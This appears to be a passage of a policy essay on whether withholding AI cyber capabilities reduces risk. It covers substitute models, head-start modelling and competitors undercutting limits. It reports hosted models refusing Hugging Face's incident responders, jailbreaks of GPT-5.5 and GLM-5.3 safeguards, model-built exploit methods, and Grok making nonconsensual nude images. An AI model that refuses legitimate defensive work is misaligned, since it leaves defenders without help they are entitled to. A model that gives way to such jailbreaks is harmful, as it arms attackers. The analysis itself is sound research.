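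Companies have a reason to count only the risk a release adds to that of existing models, since a smaller figure makes the release easier to defend. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety framework allows the company to justify a release by comparing its risk with that of competitors' models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns about also counting models that competitors are expected to release. Each company could then act recklessly in part because it expected the others to. To prevent this, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends first deciding how much total risk is tolerable, then comparing each added risk with that fixed limit.

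The two comparisons are useful for different questions. A fixed baseline shows whether the total has become too high. To judge what withholding one model would achieve, the right comparison is with whatever attackers can use at the time, because the developer can withhold only that model.

### What AISLE tested

Mythos Preview is a good test of the argument about substitutes, because Anthropic published some of the flaws it had found and other companies tried to find the same flaws with models that anyone could use.

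The best-known example is a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One function sets aside 128 bytes of memory and fills 32 of them with standard information. It then copies in data that a stranger sent over the network, without checking that the data fits into the remaining 96 bytes. The stranger can send up to 400 bytes, so as many as 304 can spill into neighbouring memory, where they can change what the computer does next.

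All eight models in AISLE's test spotted this flaw. Fort writes in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that AISLE gave the models hints with the code, telling them that the function handled data from the network and that the sender controlled the length. Most of the models were open-weight, though Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was not. The smallest cost $0.11 per million tokens, but the eight also included DeepSeek R1, a large model with 671 billion parameters.

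An attacker who starts with nothing has to find a suspicious place in the code, recognise the flaw there, and build an attack that works. AISLE's test covered the second step. Searching the code is hard because the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the system, has about 35,000 files. A model that raised a false alarm on 1 file in 100 would produce about 350 false alarms, and someone would have to check each one. The models' false alarms on the repaired FreeBSD code suggest that this would be a real problem.

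Building the attack was also harder than recognising the flaw. The instructions took up more than 1,000 bytes, but the flaw left room for only 304. Mythos Preview got around this by splitting the attack across 15 requests. When Fort explained the size problem to the other models and asked for a solution, none suggested that method. Some proposed other methods that looked plausible, but AISLE didn't test them. Fort wrote that the tests did not show that open models could find and exploit the flaw by themselves.

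The results were worse on the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which depends on a counter getting so large that it wraps around to the beginning. AISLE prompted the models to consider wraparound, which gave away much of the answer, but only gpt-oss-120b explained the whole flaw. Qwen3 32B incorrectly described the code as "robust to such scenarios."

Anthropic had given Mythos Preview much less help. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a prompt that amounted to asking the model to find a security flaw in a program. The model could read all the code, run the program and test its guesses. Anthropic ran many copies on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws.

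### Semgrep's test and the replies

Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning tools, tried to narrow the gap between the two tests. For *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it gave five models the whole file containing each vulnerability and asked them to find it. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, and each had eight tries per file.

None of the 80 runs produced a complete and correct explanation. Models named the right function as their main finding in only three runs (GPT-5.4 twice on FreeBSD and Qwen once on OpenBSD). They did much better when Semgrep showed them only the function with the flaw. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained part of the FreeBSD flaw every time, but Gemini still missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight tries.

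The test supports Semgrep's view that finding a flaw is much harder than confirming one someone else has found. It is weaker evidence about what a patient attacker could do, because a model that found the flaw in 5% of its runs would still miss it in all eight tries about two-thirds of the time. Anthropic needed about a thousand runs on OpenBSD to find that flaw and several dozen others. Semgrep didn't run Mythos Preview on the same test, so nobody knows how often the model would have succeeded.

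The method matters as much as the number of tries. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs but found it every time in Vidoc Security's test. *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* says Vidoc had the model divide the file into sections, then assigned a fresh copy of the model to each one. Vidoc's staff chose the file but not the sections, so they gave less of a hint than AISLE did. They didn't try to build the full FreeBSD attack.

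AISLE had answered the complaint about hints a few days before Semgrep published. Fort's *System Over Model* presents a simple scanner that sends every file in a project to a cheap model, asks it about common kinds of memory error, then has it recheck its findings. gpt-oss-120b found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs on the file containing it, and correctly reported nothing about it in the repaired version. OpenAI's smallest hosted model, GPT-5.4 nano, found the flaw in two of three runs.

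Fort then ran the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel for ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks, and AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 that looked most promising. Several were real bugs that nobody had reported, including a memory error about 26 years old. All of this work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in model use. Fort doesn't report using the scanner to find the OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found, or building an attack from any of the scanner's findings.

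The independent researcher clearbluejar then tried the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models that run on a home computer, and reported the results in *System Over Model, Tested*. The first run, with Google's Gemma 4 31B, missed the known flaw and listed 30 findings as valid, only one of which was a real defect. Gemma found the known flaw in all 17 repeat runs on the right file, so the miss was bad luck. False alarms were the lasting problem, though an extra step that checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw cut the list from 30 to 5.

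Someone who knows how to set up such a system could therefore already find many flaws without Mythos Preview. AISLE later counted more than 200 published vulnerabilities it had found with widely available models or models derived from open-source ones. An attacker with the same skills could presumably have done something similar. Withholding Mythos Preview would have made that attacker's search slower and more tedious, but not impossible.

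The case for withholding a model is stronger for its ability to build attacks than for its ability to find flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most of which measured attack-building, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level in May, but the organisations were also spending far more on looking for them, so the evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

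flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* points out that the group Calif.io had publicly exploited the FreeBSD flaw with Opus 4.6 on March 29, nine days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. FreeBSD had published its fix three days before the exploit, and a fix shows attackers where to look, which made the job easier than starting from nothing. Still, a publicly available model was an adequate substitute for Mythos Preview in exploiting the flaw once it was known, at least for experts.

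### Who is delayed

A single figure for marginal risk can hide the difference between attackers who have substitutes and those who don't. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models three groups mathematically. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, buy access through a middleman or use a comparable foreign model. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Ordinary defenders, such as small organisations and volunteer maintainers, often can't get substitutes the way attackers can.

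Commey assumes that each member of a group has a constant chance of finding a substitute, written as a yearly rate, λ. The average wait is 1/λ years, and after t years a share e^(−λt) of the group still has no substitute. Commey starts with λS = 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, an average wait of just over a year, and λD = 0.70 for defenders, an average of about 17 months.

Those are the only people who gain from a release, since everyone else already has something as good. If the model adds an amount of useful capability q to someone who has no substitute, releasing it raises the group's expected capability at time t by q·e^(−λt). Six months after the decision, with q the same for everyone, the results are:

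| Group | Assumed rate per year | Share with a substitute | What release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 38% | 0.62q |
| Ordinary defenders | 0.70 | 30% | 0.70q |
| Opportunistic attackers | Close to 0 | Close to 0% | Nearly all of q |

On these assumptions, withholding takes more from defenders than from the sophisticated attackers it is meant to stop. The relative difference grows over time. After two years, release would add 0.25q to defenders and 0.15q to sophisticated attackers.

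But attackers and defenders may not find the model equally useful. In the fuller version of the calculation, Commey sets q at 1.10 for sophisticated attackers and 0.95 for defenders. With those values, release helps attackers slightly more than defenders for about the first seven months, and helps defenders more after that. A temporary limit can therefore make sense even if a permanent one with the same rates would not.

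The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows how a limit can delay defenders. The company's response team wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruding agent. According to Commey, the team first tried leading hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. It finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers. The safeguards blocked the victim as they would an attacker, and any attacker could also have downloaded GLM 5.2. One case can't show how often this happens, and nobody has reported how much time the team lost.

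The weakest part of Commey's model is probably its assumption that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. If another company publishes a comparable open-weight model, both groups can download it on the same day. The difference between them then depends on which group can put it to use faster. Commey acknowledges leaving out such shared events.

### Attackers with few substitutes

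Opportunistic attackers can reverse the conclusion. They don't steal models or build scanners, so their rate is close to zero, and a public release gives them nearly everything the model can offer. There are also many of them, and a release can attract more.

For example, suppose q is 1 for everyone and a unit of capability prevents twice as much harm in defenders' hands as it causes in attackers' hands. After six months, releasing the model adds 0.70 units of capability to defenders, which prevents 1.41 units of harm, and 0.62 to sophisticated attackers, which causes 0.62 units of harm. If these are the only groups, release prevents more harm than it causes. But opportunistic attackers gain the full 1 and cause 1 more unit of harm, which raises the total to 1.62 and makes withholding the better choice. These weights are invented, and the calculation leaves out the extra harm from being unable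 to recall open weights, but the example shows that the decision can depend on opportunistic attackers, who barely appear in the debate over AISLE's tests.

Those tests are weak evidence about this group because the people running them were experts who knew which kinds of flaw to ask about and could recognise a false alarm. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a system, left it running overnight, and had a complete, working attack in the morning. For someone without that training, 30 findings of which 29 are wrong are a poor substitute for a working attack.

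Even an imperfect filter can prevent harm, because opportunistic attackers may give up after a few refusals. Sophisticated attackers may get past a filter or remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, but a developer that judges its filters only by whether the best attackers can beat them will underestimate how much harm they prevent.

Commey therefore doesn't conclude that developers should release everything. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, the best option was releasing open weights with safeguards in 43.6%, giving defenders early access before a public release in 31.3%, keeping the model restricted in 18.3%, and releasing open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Restriction was best in only 2.5% of the combinations that assumed the least damage from opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2% of those that assumed the most. These shares aren't probabilities that a policy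 is right, and they change with the range of assumptions. Restriction's share rose to 32.3% with a wider range and fell to 7.7% with a narrower one.

### When a head start works

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview mainly to give defenders a head start. A defender who has found a flaw is still exposed until the repair is installed, so the head start works only if defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute for the model and before the developer releases it to the public.

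Commey calculates the chance of this with two more quantities. The deployment rate, μ, is how quickly defenders turn access into working protection, so the average time is 1/μ years. The window, τ, is the time until public release. At each moment in the window, the chance that defenders finish just then is proportional to μe^(−μt), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute is e^(−λS·t). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives Commey's Proposition 5:

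P = μ/(μ + λS) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders beat attackers in a race with no time limit. The second part lowers that chance because the developer will release the model at the end of the window.

If defenders need three months on average (μ = 4 per year) and attackers have Commey's starting rate for sophisticated attackers, 0.95 per year, the chance that defenders are ready first is 4/4.95, or 0.81. If the developer waits six months (τ = 0.5), the chance that at least one side is ready in that time is 0.92. Multiplying the two gives about a 74% chance of a real head start. If attackers instead need only two months on average (λS = 6), the first figure falls to 4/10 and the second rises to nearly 1, so the chance of a real head start is about 40%.

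In the second case, delaying the release longer would hardly help. Even if the developer never released the model, the chance that defenders finish their repairs in time would stay at 40%, because attackers would usually find a substitute first. Doubling the defenders' speed would raise that chance to 57%. When substitutes are spreading quickly, a developer can do more good by paying people to check and install repairs than by delaying the release further.

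These figures describe one typical defender. The formula leaves out mistaken repairs, leaks by approved users, and the number of defenders who get access.

Commey calls the rates illustrative assumptions, and the values of 4 and 6 in these examples aren't measurements either. Project Glasswing shows how hard it would be to choose a realistic μ. The two-week average for patching a serious open-source bug excludes the many bugs that maintainers hadn't yet patched, and users still have to install each patch. The attackers' rate is even harder to estimate, because the publication date of a comparable model doesn't show when a particular criminal group learned to use it.

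It isn't clear when the window for Mythos ended. Anyone could use Fable 5 from June, but attackers who couldn't get past its filters still couldn't use the most dangerous abilities.

### What evidence of prevented harm would look like

Nobody can observe an attack that didn't happen, so a year without a disaster could mean that withholding worked, that the model was less dangerous than the developer thought, or that attackers were slow to change their methods. Some sceptics noted that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several hacking tests, without a catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that many of those tests were too easy to separate the two models and that some used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. The uneventful release of GPT-5.5 is therefore only weak evidence about what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been released.

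Estimates can partly make up for the lack of direct evidence on whether withholding prevents harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides cyberattacks, such as ransomware against a small business, into steps and estimates the risk twice, first assuming that criminals make no significant use of AI and then assuming that all of them use it fully. The difference is the risk added by AI as a whole. To estimate how much harm withholding a single model prevents, researchers would have to compare the risk when criminals have every model with the risk when they have every model except that one. That difference would be much smaller and harder to estimate.

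Direct evidence is easier to imagine for cybersecurity than for most other dangers, because repairs and attacks both have dates. For example, a Glasswing partner might find a flaw in April, install the repair in May, and have records of an intruder trying and failing to use the same flaw in August. If investigators could also show that the intruder had found the flaw with a newly available model, the case would be a good example of harm that the head start prevented. A few dozen such cases would be better evidence than another count of flaws found.

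A developer could also compare organisations that got access at different times. Anthropic admitted about 50 organisations to Project Glasswing in April and about 150 more in June, so researchers could check whether the first group suffered fewer serious break-ins between those dates. The comparison would be biased, because Anthropic chose the first group partly for its importance, and important companies attract more attacks. Choosing at random among equally qualified applicants would remove that bias, but the number of break-ins would still be small. If 2% of organisations normally suffered a serious break-in over two months, a group of 150 would have about three. Halving the risk would leave one or two, and chance could easily explain the difference.

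Better records would be a more practical start. Commey asks developers to record who received early access, how long they took to install protection, how often safeguards blocked defensive work, and when substitutes became available. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether early access gave defenders a head start or never protected anyone. Records of blocked attackers would also help if they showed whether the attacker gave up or succeeded with another model, but developers usually can't see what happens after a refusal.

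The public record mostly covers software flaws. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Later totals count repairs but not any attacks those repairs prevented. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to pass AI-discovered flaws to the people who can fix them. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly repairs followed or how much harm they prevented.

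Evaluations also often lack a basic comparison with existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues had pointed out this gap, but more than two years later, in November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reported that most evaluations still didn't make the comparison systematically.

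## Whether competitors release what others withhold

A developer that withholds a feature will probably be told that a competitor will release it anyway, and sometimes one does. The competitor undercuts the developer if it offers the feature with weaker safeguards and gains users as a result. A competitor can also build an equally capable model and restrict it too, in which case the developer loses its lead but its limit remains mostly effective.

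Suppose one company refuses to copy people's voices and a second starts copying them for any paying customer. The second company has undercut the first if customers switch to get that feature. If the second company instead copies voices only for approved hospitals, fraudsters are no better off than before.

Testers can measure what a rival's model can do and how easily people get past its safeguards, but they can rarely find out why its users chose it. In many supposed cases of undercutting, the evidence therefore shows only that one company held something back, another released something similar, and the first then relented, which it might have done even without the competitor's release.

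### How soon OpenAI matched Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. About three weeks later, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was roughly as good at hacking.

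The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on AISI's hardest security tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4 succeeded 52.4% of the time. AISI also had the models attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network that nobody was defending. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two.

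Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in three. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better. But the new version also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Anthropic probably still had a lead, though a much shorter one than it had predicted.

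Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend is compatible with this. The trend is based on published models, so it doesn't account for what a rival has nearly finished, and Anthropic couldn't see OpenAI's unreleased work either. AISI thought that hacking skill was a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. If so, any company that improves those two things will produce models that are skilled at hacking, whether or not it is trying to.

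OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the general public while Anthropic was still restricting Mythos Preview, but mostly both companies were restricting their models. OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version and gave less restricted versions only to vetted defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI did the same in August with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement in June, with filters on Fable 5 and access to Mythos 5 only for vetted users.

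The quality of OpenAI's safeguards is harder to judge. AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every hacking request OpenAI had flagged as malicious. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Six hours of expert work would be little effort for an organised criminal group but would probably stop a casual attacker. GPT-5.5 may therefore have given such a group a substitute for Mythos Preview within weeks.

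The Decoder suggested that Anthropic had not needed the extra caution. That judgement depends on hindsight, because Anthropic had to decide before anyone had published a comparison.

Competition from GPT-5.5 may also have encouraged Anthropic to start selling Fable 5 less than six weeks after AISI's results. The timing fits this explanation, but it also fits Anthropic's explanation that its new filters were ready. Competition seems to have affected Fable 5's usage cap more than its safeguards, since in July Anthropic relaxed the cap but made the cybersecurity filter stricter.

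### How far behind open-weight models are

A rival that publishes its model weights is a bigger problem for a developer that withholds something, since the rival's safeguards won't last. Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with hosted ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking tests to place the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI also tracks the gap in general ability.

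| Source | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Gap behind hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Separate security tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate security tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | A full simulated attack | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | A full simulated attack | Weaker than a model from 7 months earlier |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
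| Epoch AI | The best since January 2026 | Index of general ability | 4 months on average |

In 2025 AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months, so open-weight models were catching up. But the hosted models that GLM-5.2 matched, such as Opus 4.6, came out before Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its figures couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

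DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's tests, because when the model occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again until it agreed. It was also much cheaper than Opus 4.5, which had similar skills. On tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so an attacker could make more than 40 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

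Even a careful developer has few lasting ways to protect an open-weight model. In October AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data worked well for models that deal with proteins, but that fine-tuning might reverse the effect.

### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Between those dates, AISI tested the model with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

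*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models. On The Last Ones, a test with a 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never produced an attack that could run the attacker's own commands for any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so for 20 on average.

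Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. The American models attempted it because the testers had switched off their safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. Someone who can't get around those safeguards may therefore find Kimi K3 more useful than a stronger model that refuses.

TechInformed reported that Moonshot has since published the weights. The test results were public by then, so the company released the weights knowing that two governments had found its safeguards ineffective against hacking requests.

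### GLM-5.3

Zhipu AI, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, launched GLM-5.3 in August, a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Zhipu reported that the model had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one hacking test, CyberGym, but did worse than Western models on others. If Zhipu compared it with the public version of Fable 5, that version's filters would have lowered its score.

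Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that the models the company had been expecting "have now arrived". Like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

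Anthropic had a commercial reason to portray a free competitor as dangerous, and the finding also made Project Glasswing look farsighted. But 12 days earlier, CAISI had published its own assessment that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security firm Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it still trailed the leading hosted models.

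It is less clear whether GLM-5.3 had fully caught up with Mythos Preview. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model scored about as well as the top closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Counted back from October, that is about the time of Mythos Preview. But the open-weight model launched in August, and counting from then gives early 2026, when Anthropic's best public model was Opus 4.6 or an older one.

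GLM-5.3 was good enough to do damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described a controlled test in which it built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, working from fixes that Mozilla had made but users hadn't yet received. This is a problem for the head-start strategy, because each fix Mozilla made with Mythos Preview's help also gave attackers with weaker models a lead they could use against anyone who hadn't updated.

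GLM-5.3 offers much of what Anthropic withheld, with far weaker safeguards. It is mostly unknown whether it gained users because of Anthropic's limits. The best evidence concerns its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's security team used that less restricted model to defend the company after hosted models refused to analyse the attack on its systems.

In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can then stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article finds this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The article also reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of advanced models don't yet cover open-source ones. The reviews therefore leave out the developers most likely to offer what hosted models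 withhold.

By the time GLM-5.3 came out, the leading companies had more capable models. AISI built a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models, with their cyber safeguards off, broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, something comparable to GPT-6 Astra could be free to download between January and April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, but a developer that wants to give defenders a head start should probably plan for months rather than years.

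### Image generators in 2022

Stability AI's release of Stable Diffusion is the usual example of a company forcing a rival to loosen its restrictions. Stability published the model's weights in August 2022, when OpenAI still had a waiting list for DALL-E 2. Anyone with a good graphics card could then make pictures at home and remove the safety filter by editing a few lines of code. OpenAI dropped its waiting list about five weeks later, having lifted its ban on uploading photographs of faces earlier the same month.

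It is suspicious that OpenAI relaxed its restrictions twice in such a short time, and it had an obvious reason to worry about losing users. However, it had been widening access since May, before Stable Diffusion's weights were public. OpenAI credited better safeguards, but a company responding to competition might well have said the same. An internal plan for the changes, dated before August, would settle the question.

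OpenAI still kept its rules against sexual and violent pictures and kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers. If Stable Diffusion had any effect, it was much more on how many people could use DALL-E 2, and how soon, than on what they could make.

### Copied voices and face searches

The start-up ElevenLabs opened its voice-cloning tool to the public in January 2023, 14 months before OpenAI announced its own, Voice Engine. Within days people were using the ElevenLabs tool to make celebrities appear to say offensive things, and the company restricted cloning to paying customers. OpenAI therefore could not keep voice cloning from fraudsters by withholding Voice Engine, because other tools were already on sale.

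OpenAI nevertheless withheld custom voices for about 21 months, which is evidence that a company can withhold a feature while its competitors sell it. OpenAI probably lost little revenue by waiting, because it earned its money from other products. A start-up that sold only voices could hardly have done the same. ElevenLabs has since taken some interest in the dangers too, and in February 2026 AISI announced a partnership with the company on voice AI security.

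PimEyes, a face search service anyone can use, and Clearview AI, which mainly serves the police, were both operating before OpenAI switched off identification in GPT-4V. They were already better than GPT-4V for harmful uses such as identifying a stranger on a train, but they didn't replace legitimate uses such as telling a blind person whether a grandchild was smiling in a photograph. Face search returns a list of matching web pages, which doesn't describe anyone's expression.

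OpenAI kept its ban on identification anyway, so the face-search companies don't seem to have put it under much pressure.

### Grok's undressing pictures

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. xAI had long promoted Grok as less restricted than its competitors. In August 2025 the company added a "spicy" setting for sexual images and videos, which the main products of OpenAI and Google didn't offer.

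Around Christmas 2025, X added a button that let users edit any picture on the site with Grok, including photographs other people had posted of themselves. Users asked Grok to put women into bikinis or see-through clothes. Grok often complied and posted the results in public replies, where the women and their followers could see them. Users generated thousands of nude images, some of minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

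X first responded on January 9, 2026, by limiting Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers. This made abusers easier to trace, but critics objected that X was now charging for the abuse. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend. On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Later that month, the European Commission opened a formal investigation.

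It is fairly clear that X restricted the feature because of public complaints and government pressure. It acted within about two weeks of the first widespread complaints, tightened its rules again after governments intervened, and had shown no sign of planning either change. There is less evidence that the permissive feature drew users to xAI from other companies. Heavy use in early January shows that people wanted to make such pictures, but many of them were already on X and could do so by pressing a new button.

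The scandal also didn't lead competitors to rush to match Grok. OpenAI shelved ChatGPT's adult mode two months later, although Grok already offered sexual conversation. OpenAI gave other reasons, so the decision doesn't prove that Grok's example deterred it. But it does show that OpenAI could hold back from a market it had publicly planned to enter, even with a rival already there.

### The EU ban

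The EU's ban on nudification apps took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The EU had amended its AI Act in the year after the Grok scandal. The scandal probably increased support for a ban, but apps made only for undressing people were a problem long before Grok, and lawmakers might have acted anyway.

The AI Act bans selling, deploying or using an AI system that produces realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without their "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). It separately bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

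The EU ban on AI nudification apps lets a general image editor stay on the market if it has adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The ban may be narrower than X's January rule, because a picture that puts a woman in a bikini against her will might not show the intimate parts or explicit activity that the ban covers.

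A law like this could prevent undercutting where a developer's own limit can't, because it also applies to companies that would otherwise profit from having no safeguards. But that depends on enforcement. Nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online in the EU on the day the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The sites drew more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. Only one site, which was subject to Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline.

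One day is too short to judge a law, but in the week before, 81 members of the European Parliament had already complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper system for enforcing the ban. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading. Pressing these companies may work better than pursuing each site, because a small operator abroad can ignore a fine more easily than it can do without app stores and advertising.

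### Rules that allow for rivals

Some developers' safety policies also take account of what competitors release. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs. A new clause allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

To use the clause, OpenAI must first confirm that the danger to the public has changed. It must also judge that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

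The reasoning is the familiar marginal-risk argument. But "stronger than the other developer's" may be a very low standard. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64% of the time, so a model whose safeguards failed half the time would meet it. Protection therefore depends almost entirely on the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition, even though it would gain customers by relaxing its safeguards.

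GLM-5.3 launched less than three weeks before GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI could have cited it as a lax competitor. Instead, OpenAI strengthened Astra's refusals, as the jailbreak tests in its account of the release showed. This is a weak test of the clause, because GLM-5.3 was much less capable than Astra and so hadn't made Astra's abilities available to everyone. It would be a stronger test if somebody published the weights of a model as capable as Astra.

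Until February 2026, Anthropic had a stricter policy. It had committed to stop training more capable models if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did.

Its argument for dropping that commitment is that a careful developer shouldn't stop alone. This argument depends on the others carrying on at about the same speed, and on a careful company doing some good by staying in front, for example by developing safeguards that others adopt. If either assumption is false, stopping alone could still reduce the danger. And if every company reasons this way, two companies might both keep going even though each would prefer that both slow down, because each fears being the only one to stop. A promise to slow down if the other does would avoid that fear, but only if each can check what the other is doing.

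### When both companies slowed down

Later events in 2026 don't fit this reasoning well. On August 14, Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, said publicly that it didn't need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Four days later OpenAI, which had already slowed Astra's development, announced that it was pausing some other work. In November Anthropic delayed its next training run without waiting for anyone else.

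Both companies were preparing to go public in August, which ought to have made falling behind more damaging. But companies compete for staff as well as customers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would leave without a pause. OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems and its head of ethics, among others. A developer that needs cautious researchers to build its models can lose them by moving too fast. However, Freedman also expected market pressure to affect how long any slowdown lasted.

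The pressure from competitors seems to depend heavily on the product. OpenAI held back Voice Engine, which earned it little, for far longer than it did Astra, its most important model.

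## Criteria for a justified limit and who applies them

The criteria that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set for themselves are mostly capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. These thresholds define when a company must act, but provide little guidance on how much it may reduce a product's usefulness.

### What a threshold decides

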